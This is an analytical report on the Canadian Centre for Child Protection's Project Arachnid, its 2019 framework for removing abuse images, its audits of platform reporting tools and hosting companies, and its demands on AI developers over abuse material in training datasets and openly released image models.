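# What the Canadian Centre for Child Protection Demands of Technology Companies and AI Developers

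## The 2019 framework for removing images of abused children

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) is a national charity in Winnipeg, Manitoba. It runs Cybertip.ca, the tipline through which Canadians report the sexual exploitation of children online, and Project Arachnid, a system that searches the web for known images of child sexual abuse and asks the companies hosting them to take them down. It also campaigns for technology companies, and more recently AI developers, to do far more than the law requires. In its demands, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images and videos that meet a criminal-law definition, while harmful/abusive images are a wider group of pictures that are tied to a child's abuse, or used to sexualise or degrade a child, but may not break any criminal law.

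The charity began as an organisation for finding missing children. Its executive director, Lianna McDonald, told the SafeToNet Foundation in a podcast interview that a Winnipeg family founded it after their 13-year-old daughter, Candace Derksen, was abducted and murdered. In the mid-1990s the staff began to see children disappear after meeting someone online. Cybertip.ca, then a Manitoba pilot project, took its first report on 26 September 2002, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *20 Years of Serving Canadians* (2022). The federal government made the tipline part of its national strategy in 2004, and since 2011 Cybertip.ca has been the body designated under federal law to receive reports from Canadian internet providers. C3P is independent of government but has federal support. The tipline received about 30,000 reports from the public in 2025.

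### How Project Arachnid works

Project Arachnid, which C3P launched in January 2017, searches the web for images of abused children instead of relying on people to find and report each one, as a tipline does. According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021), a crawler (a program that opens web pages one after another) starts from addresses that people have reported to Cybertip.ca and from pages that have carried such material before. These include pages on the ordinary web and on the dark web, where networks such as Tor hide who runs a site and who visits it.

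When the crawler finds an image, a video or an archive of files, it computes a hash, which *Obligations of Online Service Providers to Fight Against Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Lannier, 2026) describes as a numeric value that serves as an image's fingerprint. Arachnid compares that value with a list of hashes of files that analysts or police have already judged. An exact hash changes completely if anyone resizes the picture or alters a single pixel, so Arachnid also uses approximate matching, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA software, which tolerates small changes. Both methods detect only copies of images already on the list, so they miss newly generated ones.

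If the hash matches, Arachnid automatically sends a removal notice to the company with the most immediate control over the file, usually the site's operator or its host. If there is no match but the file is on a site known to carry CSAM, it joins a queue for a human analyst. McDonald said three people look at an image before a notice goes out. Today 76 analysts at 18 organisations in 17 countries share this work, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*. On the dark web there is generally no identifiable host to notify, so C3P only records what it found. Elsewhere, the crawler returns every 24 hours and sends another notice if the file is still there.

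Arachnid can open only publicly accessible pages. Social networks and messaging services keep much of their content behind accounts and in private conversations, and C3P wrote in 2019 that the crawler could not access content on some of the world's largest technology companies' services because they operate as "walled gardens". Its totals therefore cover image hosts, file hosts, forums and pornography sites on the open web, and a low count for a famous platform is not evidence that it hosts little abuse material.

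By December 2019 Arachnid had processed more than 96 billion images and flagged more than 13 million for human review, and C3P had sent nearly 5 million notices. About 85 per cent of the notices concerned victims whom, as far as C3P could tell, the police had not identified. The figures need some care. C3P's launch release, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Thousands of Children Exploited Online Daily and Society is Failing Them*, presented 13.5 million as child sexual abuse images that Arachnid had detected, while the framework published alongside it describes the flagged images as potential cases for analysts to examine. Nor does a notice correspond to an image. Between 2018 and 2020 C3P sent 3.8 million notices about 626,000 files and archives, roughly six for each. (The same later count gives only 2.2 million notices for 2018 and 2019 together, which is hard to square with the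 nearly 5 million of December 2019 unless C3P was counting in two different ways.)

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Canada needs Bill C-34 to help protect children online* reports that, as of 1 July 2026, Project Arachnid had processed 176 billion images, flagged 126 million and sent more than 141 million notices to more than 1,500 providers in nearly 100 countries. The Centre's earlier *Eight years of Project Arachnid* gave a total of 47 million notices, also to just over 1,500 providers. About two thirds of the notices have therefore been sent since then, and they seem to have gone to much the same number of companies. A host that ignores one file for a month receives about thirty notices, so the growth could come from more files, from more hosts that ignore notices, or from both.

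### Why C3P rejects the criminal test

In August 2017, C3P's analysts began archiving the images they found by running Arachnid. Around the same time, C3P began receiving hashes and other data from police and from its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Analysts could then match a single picture to a series by the child's clothes or the room she was in. They found many pictures taken just before or after an assault that showed neither abuse nor nudity, and others that showed children suffering violence but nothing overtly sexual. To C3P's knowledge, neither kind met criminal definitions anywhere, and companies had no duty to remove them.

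At the end of 2019, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) published *How We Are Failing Children: Changing the Paradigm*, which proposes a different basis for removing images. The French edition is *Nos manquements envers les enfants*. The report argues that companies are wrong to use criminal law's test when deciding what to remove. Legislators define crimes narrowly because a conviction carries grave penalties, and courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to avoid punishing innocent people. Deleting a file sends nobody to prison, and its purpose is to protect the child in the picture, so C3P thinks a "more likely than not" standard is enough.

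The framework replaces the criminal test with two questions. Would a reasonable person think that the person in the image is a child, and would they think that the image's presence online harms that child? If the answer to both is yes, the image should come down at once. A child is anyone under 18. If the person in the image is more likely than not under 18, the company removes it and keeps it down until that person, or someone with authority to act for them, supplies verifiable proof that the person is 18 or over. The proof should surely concern the person's age when the picture was taken, though the wording leaves this unclear. C3P later had to explain this to a provider who argued that the 15-year-old in some images was by now an adult.

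The questions lead to three classes of image. The first covers everything recorded during a sexually abusive incident, including recordings the child appears to have made and any harmless-looking picture cut from an illegal one. The second covers nude or partly nude pictures of children that have become public, typically through theft from a social media account or secret photography, and that someone is using in a sexualised context. C3P extends this class to pictures of clothed children where the use is plainly sexual. The third covers images of a child suffering physical abuse, torture or restraint, whether or not they are sexual. Where an image shows several children, the assessment is based on the youngest.

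Whether an image belongs in the second class can depend on where it appears. A holiday photograph is innocent in a family album but belongs in class two if it is posted on a forum for people with a sexual interest in children. A notice about one web address can target only the forum copy. A hash contains no information about where the photograph appears, so a company that added it to a general blocking list would risk deleting the parents' copy as well.

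C3P cites the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as its authority, particularly the rights to privacy and identity and Article 3, which makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. The convention gives C3P a stronger case against governments than against companies. Article 3 addresses welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures, and the United States, home to many of the largest platforms, has signed the convention but never ratified it.

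### Who does what

C3P asks governments to agree on international criteria for removal. Hotlines help write those criteria, then assess images and send removal notices. Companies should remove images when a trusted hotline or another competent authority tells them to, or when the child or family asks. They should also look for such images themselves and share tools and data. Firms that provide connections or infrastructure but don't handle the images can refuse to serve negligent or complicit operators. If companies decline to adopt the principles, C3P wants governments to step in, a position that later became its campaign for statutory duties.

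C3P sorts companies by how they respond to CSAM. Proactive companies search for it and try to keep it off their servers. Reactive companies remove it when they get a notice but do not look for it. Resistant companies dispute notices because they doubt that the image shows a child or do not accept that it is illegal. Non-compliant companies ignore notices or refuse to remove even clear CSAM. Complicit companies knowingly allow it and may shield the customers who post it. The same company can be proactive about some images and resistant about others.

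C3P was most interested in those that resisted removing images, because they included large, reputable companies as well as marginal ones. If a child showed any sign of puberty, some left the picture up until police could prove the child's age. C3P reports that companies refused to remove images of children whom its analysts judged to be between 10 and 12. McDonald told the SafeToNet Foundation that C3P took a hundred disputed images to a leading forensic paediatrician, who found that every one was CSAM. But the same paediatrician trains C3P's analysts each year, and McDonald did not explain how C3P chose the images.

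### One still, two tests

C3P gives the example of a video that opens on a girl standing beside a bed in a dress and goes on to record her abuse. Someone could post a still from the opening seconds on its own.

Hotlines apply their national criminal law and also an international standard called Baseline, which Interpol uses to isolate the worst material, illegal almost everywhere. INHOPE's *Fighting to free the world*, the hotline network's reference guide, explains that Baseline requires a real child who shows no sign of puberty or only the first signs. The child must also be involved in sexual activity or witness it, and the picture must have a clear sexual focus. The still meets the first two conditions and fails the rest. National definitions are broader than Baseline, but in C3P's experience they generally don't cover a dressed child in a bedroom either, so a moderator with only this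 file would leave it up.

The framework's first question is easy, since anyone would say that this is a child. The second depends on information outside the frame. The still looks like an ordinary snapshot to a stranger, but it comes from the day of the girl's abuse and shows her face. C3P reports that offenders post such stills to direct one another to the full recording. C3P had surveyed 150 survivors of recorded abuse, and nearly 70 per cent said they worried constantly about being recognised by someone who had seen the images; thirty said this had happened. The answer to the second question is therefore yes, so the still falls into the first class and the host should delete it.

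C3P's reasonable person therefore has to be well informed. Only somebody with access to the series knows where the still came from, and the host doesn't have that access. If the company insists on judging for itself, it will see only a dressed child every time. Accepting the first class of images therefore means accepting that companies must act on a hotline's word, so the two demands have to be accepted or rejected together.

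### Free expression

In the framework's FAQ, C3P first argues that the right to speak does not include a right to violate someone else's rights. It cites Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which permits restrictions necessary to protect the rights or reputation of others, and notes that even American courts have held that the constitution does not protect CSAM, for instance in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). The American cases do not help much with lawful images, because they concern images that are already criminal. C3P recognises this gap and goes on to ask whether removing lawful images is censorship.

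C3P argues that removing these images is not censorship. It describes censorship as suppressing material because some people find it shocking or offensive, whereas these images harm the real child in them, who never agreed to their publication. C3P adds that companies already delete a great deal of lawful material under their terms of service, which are usually broad enough to cover these images too.

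This seems right for the still of the girl in the dress, because the harm falls on a particular child and it is hard to name anything of value that the public loses. It seems less clearly right for the third class. A video of a teacher or a soldier beating a child may be evidence, and people may share it to make the beating stop. C3P's principle, as written, contains no exception for news or documentation. Under its similar *Child safety* policy, X removes most images of physical child abuse, even those posted in outrage, but considers how severe the harm is and whether the context is newsworthy. C3P would reply that each viewing degrades the child again, whatever the poster intended. Still, Article 19's test is whether a restriction is *necessary*, and blurring a face will sometimes protect the child without destroying the record. This test matters more once governments write the removal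 criteria, as C3P wants, because the state is then restricting speech, rather than a private company enforcing its own rules.

The FAQ also addresses two practical objections. The first is that deletion might destroy leads to unidentified victims. C3P answers that most of the material in circulation is old, that at least 33 countries require providers to report suspected CSAM, and that it sends apparently new material to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who forward it to Interpol. This answer is good for illegal images but weaker for lawful ones, which providers may have no duty to report. The second objection is that the worst images should come first. C3P replies only that nobody can measure harm by looking at the worst of the worst. But more than 32 million suspect files were awaiting review by 2021, so analysts' time was scarce and they had to set priorities.

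### Who checks the hotline

C3P complains that companies apply their rules "without any real avenues for review or appeal", but its own proposal is open to the same complaint. The framework defines a trusted hotline as either one that has an agreement to work within Project Arachnid or a well-established member of INHOPE with proven methods. C3P runs Arachnid, so it helps decide, through the first route, which hotlines companies must obey. The framework offers one remedy for a mistaken notice, proof of age, which doesn't help someone who disputes that a picture came from an abusive incident or that its context is sexual.

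Three people view each image, paediatricians train the analysts every year, and governments would help set the criteria. These safeguards do not include an outside audit or a published error rate. McDonald looked forward to a time when analysts would never have to look at an image again after classifying it once. That would spare them a great deal of distress, but a single wrong classification would keep producing automatic notices wherever a copy appeared.

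C3P also argues that a hotline sending a notice should count as the child's representative, because children have a right to be heard and most of these children cannot ask for removal themselves. The argument is humane and probably describes what hotlines do correctly. But a representative takes a side, and C3P wants companies to treat the representative's request as an impartial decision. Companies already pay more attention to notices from child-protection charities than to requests from the public, a C3P witness said in parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca. An independent body that sampled hotline decisions and heard disputes after removal would address most of the concern about partiality without leaving images up during disputes.

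### Adults who look young

Suppose a 19-year-old in a lawful sexual image looks 17. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, the company removes the image, and she must provide identification to have it restored. C3P accepts this because it thinks mistakenly leaving up a sexual image of a child is far worse and far more common. Outside evidence supports the claim that this mistake is more common. BSR, a consultancy that has examined the problem for industry, notes that adolescents are hard to tell from adults in explicit images and that companies probably undercount CSAM as a result. Some detection models also overestimate the ages of children of colour.

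Nobody has measured how many adults the rule would catch. Debbie Lindsay, a paediatrician whom C3P quotes in the framework, explains that puberty is often complete by 17 in girls and 18 in boys, so a body with only slight signs of it almost certainly belongs to someone well under 18. This is a strong argument against the companies that balked at removing images of 11-year-olds. It also implies that a physically mature person's body can't show whether they are an adult. C3P acknowledged this in a 2021 report, and in that report's data it placed an image in its category for mature adolescents only where it had confirmed that the person was a minor at the time. That practice is much more cautious than the 2019 rule and would spare most adults.

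Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law*, which discusses a law on intimate images, warns that notice systems attract abusive requests and can lead to the removal of lawful, consensual sexual expression. Restricting notices to trusted hotlines deals with abusive requests, but not with honest mistakes about the age of the person pictured.

### What companies did with the wider class

The framework includes a table of how companies were responding in December 2019, by type of image and age of child. The entries for CSAM are based on experience. The entry for harmful/abusive images of children up to 12 is "unknown", because Arachnid was not then sending notices about them. C3P explained that some companies were reluctant to remove even obvious CSAM, and it inferred that harmful/abusive images often stayed online. It rated removal of such images of adolescents as unlikely. The evidence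 of company failure was therefore largely a prediction for the images C3P most wanted the framework to bring in.

C3P planned to test it with a second kind of notice, separate from the CSAM notice, which McDonald said would cite breaches of a company's terms of service. Arachnid's notices now cover both categories, as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid Privacy Policy* confirms. By C3P's later count, notices about harmful/abusive images rose from 12,512 in 2019 to 69,724 in 2020. (That the 2019 figure is not zero suggests that a few had gone out after all, or that C3P reclassified some images afterwards.)

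The results were better than C3P had predicted. Between 2018 and 2020, half of the harmful/abusive files it pursued were gone within a day and 90 per cent within 37 days. The hosts it contacted were about as quick with these files as with illegal material, since 90 per cent of CSAM of younger children was gone within 40 days. However, files can disappear for reasons unrelated to a notice, and C3P may have pursued easier cases, since it pursued only about 10,500 items in a category with 1.9 million sightings.

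## Audits of reporting tools and hosting companies, 2020 and 2021

The framework asks companies to remove an image when the child or the family requests it, and survivors had been telling the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) how hard it was to make that request. Some spent hours a day looking for pictures of their own abuse and reporting them. They described long delays, moderators who questioned their claims and, often, no answer. In September 2020 C3P reviewed the reporting menus of 15 popular services to examine the difficulties survivors faced, and published the results in *Reviewing Child Sexual Abuse Material Reporting Functions on Popular Platforms* (2020).

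### Fifteen menus in one week

C3P measured the menus against promises that companies had made six months earlier. In March 2020 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose ministers meet each year as the Five Country Ministerial, released eleven Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Roblox, Snapchat and Twitter signed up. C3P used two of the principles, which say companies "seek to" keep known CSAM off their services and to identify and combat new CSAM. Eleven of the 15 services it reviewed belonged to signatories, and the other four were TikTok, Discord, Pornhub and XVideos. C3P left out Roblox, whose chat did not carry images or videos.

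Between 16 and 23 September, analysts opened each service in a desktop browser and on an iPhone. They checked whether a user could report content specifically as CSAM from a post, when reporting another user, from a direct message, and without logging in. They graded the answers on a scale. WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts and Skype had no public posts to grade. The other services' grades for posts and search results follow.

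| What a user could do from the post or search result | Services |
|---|---|
| Make no CSAM report directly | Twitter, Google Search, Discord (desktop), XVideos (images) |
| Report illegal content in general | Discord (mobile) |
| Report nudity or sexual content, but not say that a child was involved | Snapchat |
| Say that a child was involved, but not report CSAM as such | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Pornhub, XVideos (videos) |
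| Report child sexual abuse or exploitation by name | Bing |

On Bing, Microsoft's search engine, anyone could flag an image, choose "Child sexual abuse" from a short list and submit the report without an account. On Twitter, the menu attached to a tweet did not mention children. The user had to click a small "Learn more" link, scroll through a help page and find a separate form for child sexual exploitation. The form required an email address and still referred to Vine, a video service that Twitter had discontinued. It also rejected links to images in direct messages, so people could not use it to report CSAM they had received privately.

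People without a Facebook account could see some posts but could not report them. On its help pages, Facebook told them to "Ask a friend with an account to report the content", which meant asking a friend to look at a suspected image of child abuse. WhatsApp let users report a contact but not a particular image, and gave them nowhere to explain why. If they blocked the contact at the same time, the app could delete the conversation, including anything they might have shown the police.

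The abuse form on XVideos, a pornography site, required a name, home address, phone number and dated signature. The sender also had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that the information was accurate and that they owned any legal right at issue or could act for its owner.

In C3P's press release, *Review of popular web platforms finds users face major barriers*, McDonald contrasted abuse reporting with copyright reporting, saying that companies "nearly always" gave users a clear and formal way to report infringement. The contrast is embarrassing for the companies, but C3P did not grade their copyright tools as it graded their abuse menus. Twitter listed the link to its child exploitation form alongside the copyright link. XVideos' perjury statement closely resembles the one that American copyright law requires in a takedown notice, along with the sender's contact details. Copyright forms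 are easy to find because that law shields platforms from liability only if they give rights holders somewhere to send notices, but the forms are not especially easy to fill in. C3P wants abuse reporting tools to be as visible as copyright tools, but without the paperwork.

Under its five recommendations, companies should create a reporting category specifically for CSAM and put it in the ordinary menu beside other violations. Reporting should work the same way on phones and computers, and for posts, users and messages. Anyone who can see an image without an account should be able to report it without one. No form should require personal information. The NZ Herald reported that New Zealand's chief censor, David Shanks, supported the recommendations. Peter Wanless, who headed the British children's charity NSPCC, said that companies that had signed the Voluntary Principles had "failed the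 first test".

### How much the menus prove

C3P's summary makes the companies look slightly worse than its detailed findings do. The summary names Bing as the only service with a function specific to CSAM. But Skype offered "Child endangerment (exploitation)" for reporting both users and images in chats, and C3P marked this as a better practice. Discord's form had an option for "Distribution of child pornography", the older legal name for the same material, though users had to find the form first. YouTube and TikTok had a less exact "Child abuse" category. C3P also states that every form required at least a name and an email address, but its walk-throughs of Twitter and Discord mention only the email address as compulsory. XVideos had a second, simpler way to report, through a button under each video that offered "Underage" as a reason and required an email address and a few words of explanation.

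The grades also depend on the week of testing and the route the analyst took. C3P tested mostly from Canada, with some checks from American and Japanese internet addresses, and chose the reporting option it thought the public would most likely use. At least three services changed their menus or wording during the review. C3P later learned that choosing "Something Else" on Facebook opened another list with separate options for "child abuse" and "sexual exploitation".

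C3P did not measure whether reports led to removal. It argues that a specific category should help moderators find the most urgent reports, which is plausible, but it could not see how companies sorted the reports they received. A moderator may treat a report marked "Nudity" and "Involves a child" the same as one marked "Child sexual abuse". Pornhub earned a middling grade for letting users report a video that "potentially features a minor", but its reporting menu does not seem to have been the main obstacle for several survivors who sought removal. John Clark, president of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), told Canadian MPs in February 2021 that these survivors had asked Pornhub to remove images of them as children and found the images still there. In several of these cases, the images came down after NCMEC contacted Pornhub directly, according to the House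 of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence of meeting #21 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

The two principles C3P relied on also don't mention menus. A company could comply with them by scanning everything its users upload, even if its reporting form was bad. The review is good evidence that reporting was needlessly difficult, but much weaker evidence that signatories had broken a promise.

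C3P sent each company its own assessment before publication so that the company could correct errors, but published no replies with the review. Nobody seems to have repeated the test since, so whether the menus have improved since 2020 is largely unknown. An exact repeat is no longer possible because Google has closed Hangouts and Microsoft has closed Skype. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later examined something broader than whether menus name CSAM: child-protection practices and spending at Google, TikTok, Twitch, Discord and X (formerly Twitter). C3P's *eSafety response* welcomed that work. European law has moved towards C3P's position on one point, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept electronic reports of illegal content and lets people report child sexual abuse offences without giving a name or email address.

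### What companies did after a notice

Project Arachnid let C3P measure what happens after a company learns about an image, which the menu review could not do. In June 2021, C3P published an analysis of Arachnid's records from 2018 to 2020. The crawler had made 5.4 million verified detections on the services of more than 760 companies.

C3P's press release, *New data-driven report shows depth of internet companies’ failure to curb spread*, described these detections as "5.4 million images of CSAM", but about 1.9 million were in the harmful/abusive category. The total also counts sightings rather than unique images, so one picture that appears on ten web pages counts ten times. C3P sent notices about only a fraction of these sightings, partly because it often treated an archive of many files as one item, some images were gone by the time an analyst reviewed them, and others were on the dark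 web.

C3P measured removal time from when it sent a notice about a file at a particular address to the last day that Arachnid found the file there. Half the files were gone within a day, but a tenth took 42 days or longer, which C3P mistakenly calls seven weeks instead of six. The files were online for longer than these figures show, because the figures leave out the time before Arachnid found them, which only the company knew. C3P also included files that were still up at the end of 2020, counting only the days up to then.

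The slowest tenth of files took at least 161 days in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 38 in 2020. C3P attributes part of the improvement after 2018 to contacting companies directly, instead of sending some notices through regional organisations as it had before.

C3P counted a reappearance when a file it had already asked a company to remove turned up at a different address on the same company's service. Only exact copies counted, so the measure is conservative, but 48 per cent of the files were still repeats. The rate rose from 21 per cent in 2018 to 55 per cent in 2020. Arachnid's record of past notices also grew every year, which weakens the evidence that companies' performance declined, because a company that changed nothing could have seen its rate go up.

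Removal speed and prevention need separate measures. The image hosts Imagevenue and ImageBam both removed 90 per cent of files within a day, but repeats made up 87.5 per cent of the files at Imagevenue and 3.2 per cent at ImageBam. C3P warns against comparing companies, because people re-upload old material on some sites and post new material on others. Some "repeats" may also be second copies that were already on the site. Still, a host that checked its files against a list of those it had already deleted could hardly reach 87.5 per cent. The German youth-protection body jugendschutz.net made much the same point in *Online Availability of Child Sexual Abuse Material* and said that C3P's results matched its own findings on file and image hosts.

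C3P also found that a tenth of CSAM files showing physically mature teenagers stayed up for 56 days or more, against 40 days for younger children, and that 73 per cent were repeats, against 46 per cent. C3P suggests that companies take such images less seriously or doubt the person's age. But most of the overall difference in removal time seems to come from one slow host, the American company Serverel, which accounted for four fifths of the items showing mature teenagers. Because C3P repeats each notice daily, the number of notices per item is a rough guide to how long it stayed up. Serverel needed about ten whether the child was younger or older. Across all other companies, the average was 6.2 notices for mature teenagers and 5.7 for younger children. C3P's explanation does fit a few companies, such as Cloudflare, which delivers copies of other firms' websites and needed about twice as many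 notices for teenagers.

### Free, the Trichans and the companies behind them

The largest source of detections was Free, a French internet provider that also ran a free file-hosting service. C3P found more than 18,000 archives there, containing nearly 1.1 million images and videos. It counted an archive's contents again each time it found another link to that archive, so the files accounted for more than 2.7 million detections, which C3P calculated as 48 per cent of the total. The headline of Forbes' *Billionaire Xavier Niel’s Telecom Giant Free Hosted 48% Of Child Sex Abuse* (2021) therefore presents a share of detections as a share of images.

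C3P had been writing to Free since 2018. In May 2021 nearly 3,000 of the archives, about one in six, were still online, and the link for reporting illicit content led to an error page. Free's parent company, Iliad, did not answer Forbes' questions on the day the study came out. *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Barker, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days of the study's release, Free deleted every file that C3P had reported and restricted uploads to its own internet customers. Barker and her co-authors work for C3P, so this is one side's account, but the timing strongly suggests that publicity, rather than three years of notices, prompted Free to act. Free's transparency report for 2024 describes a dedicated form for reporting illegal content.

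Excluding Free, 18 companies accounted for about three quarters of the items that C3P asked companies to remove. Most are little known to the public, but they matter because a picture stays online only while several businesses cooperate: the site's operator, the company that rents out the server, the registrar that sold the domain name and the networks that connect the server to everyone else. C3P normally notifies whichever company seems most likely to act, so its figures for each company leave out many of the businesses involved.

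The operator of the Trichans, a group of forums devoted mainly to the sexual exploitation of children, ignored C3P's notices, so in 2019 C3P turned to the companies supplying the forums with servers and connections. Some told it to contact the Dutch hotline instead, but several eventually cut the forums off. Each time the forums moved to a new host, C3P took its evidence to that host. The operator gave up after more than two dozen shutdowns. C3P had recorded more than 1.5 million detections on the forums over about two and a half years.

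Hosting companies have a reasonable objection to some of C3P's criticism. A company that rents out servers may be unable to see what its customers store, especially if the customers encrypt it, and so cannot compare files with a list of known images. C3P accepts this but replies that these companies can require scanning and prompt removal in their contracts with customers.

The Trichans also distort the figures by country. Servers in the Netherlands accounted for 49 per cent of notices and American servers for 33 per cent. But a host that ignores notices inflates its country's count, and the Trichans alone accounted for more than 700,000 of the Dutch notices. Without them, the United States would have come first, and nearly half of the American notices concerned Serverel. Other organisations still find a concentration in Europe. The children's charity Terre des Hommes says the Netherlands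 hosts most of Europe's known CSAM, and MLex's *EU hosts 63% of world’s CSAM webpages, IWF says in 2025 report* (2026) attributes the 63 per cent figure to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), Britain's hotline.

### What a crawl of the open web can show

Arachnid follows links from places already known for abuse images rather than sampling the internet at random, so one large network can make the totals jump or fall. Its list of known images is also skewed toward younger children, because police and hotlines have given priority to victims whose age is easier to establish. C3P acknowledges that this is why physically mature teenagers make up only about 2 per cent of its detections, and that the figure is a poor measure of how often people share images of them.

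These problems affect some findings less than others. C3P reports that the ordinary web hosted 97 per cent of the material it detected, and that the dark web served mainly as a place to share links. Without any of Free's detections, the ordinary web's share is still about 94 per cent. The IWF's *Site types analysis*, which draws on the IWF's own reports, found that 94 per cent of its addresses in 2020 were on free-to-use services. That supports C3P's concern about free hosts, although the IWF has similar blind spots because it also relies on what people can find and report.

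Companies' own reports to NCMEC show a very different pattern. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp accounted for 85.5 per cent of the 31.8 million reports in 2022, according to CTV News' *Pinterest files 1403 more child abuse material reports in 2022*. Arachnid has no access to most of what happens on those services. The NCMEC figure also doesn't show which companies carry the most abuse material, because a company that searches harder reports more. McDonald said that the rise in reports might reflect wider distribution, companies "only now starting to look under the hood", or both.

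MindGeek, then Pornhub's owner, had told the parliamentary committee that moderators looked at everything users uploaded. McDonald replied that Arachnid had confirmed apparent CSAM on MindGeek's sites at least 193 times in three years, including 66 images of prepubescent children. She did not think this number represented the scale of the problem, since it covered only obvious images of young children and images of teenagers whose age C3P had confirmed. The detections were still enough to show that MindGeek's review was unreliable. After testifying that month, MindGeek signed agreements giving it access to NCMEC's hash lists, but Clark told the committee that Pornhub had not yet started using them.

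## Demands on AI developers over training data and openly released models

C3P built Project Arachnid's list of known images to find copies on websites. In 2023, the list also helped researchers at Stanford University confirm that some of those images were in the datasets used to train popular AI image generators. These datasets are huge collections of captioned images from which the generators learn to make pictures.

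### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion online images and their captions, according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. The nonprofit LAION published it for anyone to use, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The index contains links rather than images, so developers have to download each image from its host website.

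David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote the study. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that his team relied mainly on hash matching and did not view the suspected images. The team reported matches to NCMEC, and C3P used Arachnid to confirm them where it could. Some of the pictures showed Canadian victims, according to CKPG Today's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023), though Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of technology, did not say how many.

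News reports gave the total as more than 3,200 images, which covers everything the Stanford team suspected. C3P's figure of over a thousand covers what Richardson called "known child sexual abuse images" in testimony published as the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). C3P's figure is safer to cite, but it is probably too low because the hash lists are incomplete and nobody can confirm an image whose link no longer works.

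LAION withdrew its datasets just before Stanford published, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. By then people had long since downloaded the original and trained models on it.

Even the higher number is fewer than one image in a million. Thiel thought that the pictures probably still made generators better at producing abuse images, and that some output somewhat resembled known victims. He didn't measure this effect, which would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained without the pictures. Researchers already believed that generators could produce sexual images of children without having seen any, so a clean dataset doesn't guarantee a safe model. But C3P's case for cleaning the data doesn't depend on what the model can do, because anyone who trains on these pictures is copying a record of a real child's abuse.

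Every organisation involved could shift responsibility to another. The director of Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of the index, said that filtering was LAION's job. LAION said it had developed "rigorous filters", and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it filtered the data again. Richardson told the Senate committee that companies avoid proper checks on billions of images because of the cost. Google showed that a developer could check its data before releasing a model. It built an image generator on a LAION dataset, audited the data, found pornography and racist slurs, and decided in 2022 not to make the model public.

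### NudeNet

In October 2025 C3P published an analysis of a much smaller dataset, NudeNet, which contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to train classifiers, programs that recognise nudity. These programs can protect children, for instance by stopping a child's phone from taking a nude picture.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be abuse or exploitation material, or that fell into its wider class of harmful images. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P also counted nearly 70 explicit images of children who were or appeared to be prepubescent, and more than 130 of children past puberty. These groups make up at most about half of the total, and C3P does not say how many of the other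 images were illegal. It did not search for abuse material it didn't already know about, so the true number could be much higher.

Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered NudeNet since June 2019. After C3P sent a removal notice, the images it had identified were no longer available there. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier, so at least eight seem only to have cited the dataset. Researchers who downloaded the dataset may have had illegal images on their computers without knowing it, while those who used only the classifier had just a program trained on them.

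C3P made four recommendations:

- People who distribute or use training datasets should take appropriate steps to keep abuse material out, which may include working with an organisation that can verify images.
- Distributors of datasets and AI models should let users report abusive or illegal content they discover in a dataset.
- Research ethics boards should ask where an AI project's data comes from, and require reasonable steps to exclude abuse material and protect children's privacy.
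- Governments should regulate the ethical development and use of AI.

Richardson called the problem "largely preventable". That seems fair for known images, because developers have to download the pictures anyway and could check their hashes then. But hotlines generally share their hash lists only with vetted organisations, so a student or lone programmer can follow the first recommendation only if a hotline agrees to check the data for them. The ethics boards may also need new rules, since they often exempt research on public data from full review.

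### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

An openly released model is a set of files that people can copy to their own computers and run without contacting the developer. The developer never sees their prompts or the model's output, and it cannot suspend a user or make anyone install a safer version. Deleting the files from a website does not remove the copies people already have. "We can't take that back," Richardson told O'Brien and Hadero about an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI says it did not release.

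Arachnid's hash matching also misses newly generated images, and the crawler cannot distinguish them from photographs, according to Jacques Marcoux, C3P's director of research and analytics, in Future of Good's *Canadian Centre for Child Protection warns of “growing wave*. Once someone has assessed an image, hotlines can detect later copies, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) adds realistic AI images to its hash list, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But a generator can make new images far faster than analysts can assess them.

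Marcoux said C3P saw a sharp rise in abuse material when AI tools "went public, free and open-sourced". *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) likewise dates the big change to the open image models of 2021 and 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders still prefer open models, partly because they fear that online services could identify them.

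### What C3P asks of developers

Despite this criticism, C3P does not appear to have asked for a ban on open release. Richardson asked the Senate committee for online harms legislation, a regulator that can fine companies, and age checks for some AI tools. He did not propose licences for open models, or liability for developers when other people download and misuse a model. He said companies are responsible for what their chatbots tell people, but that statement concerns services the companies run themselves.

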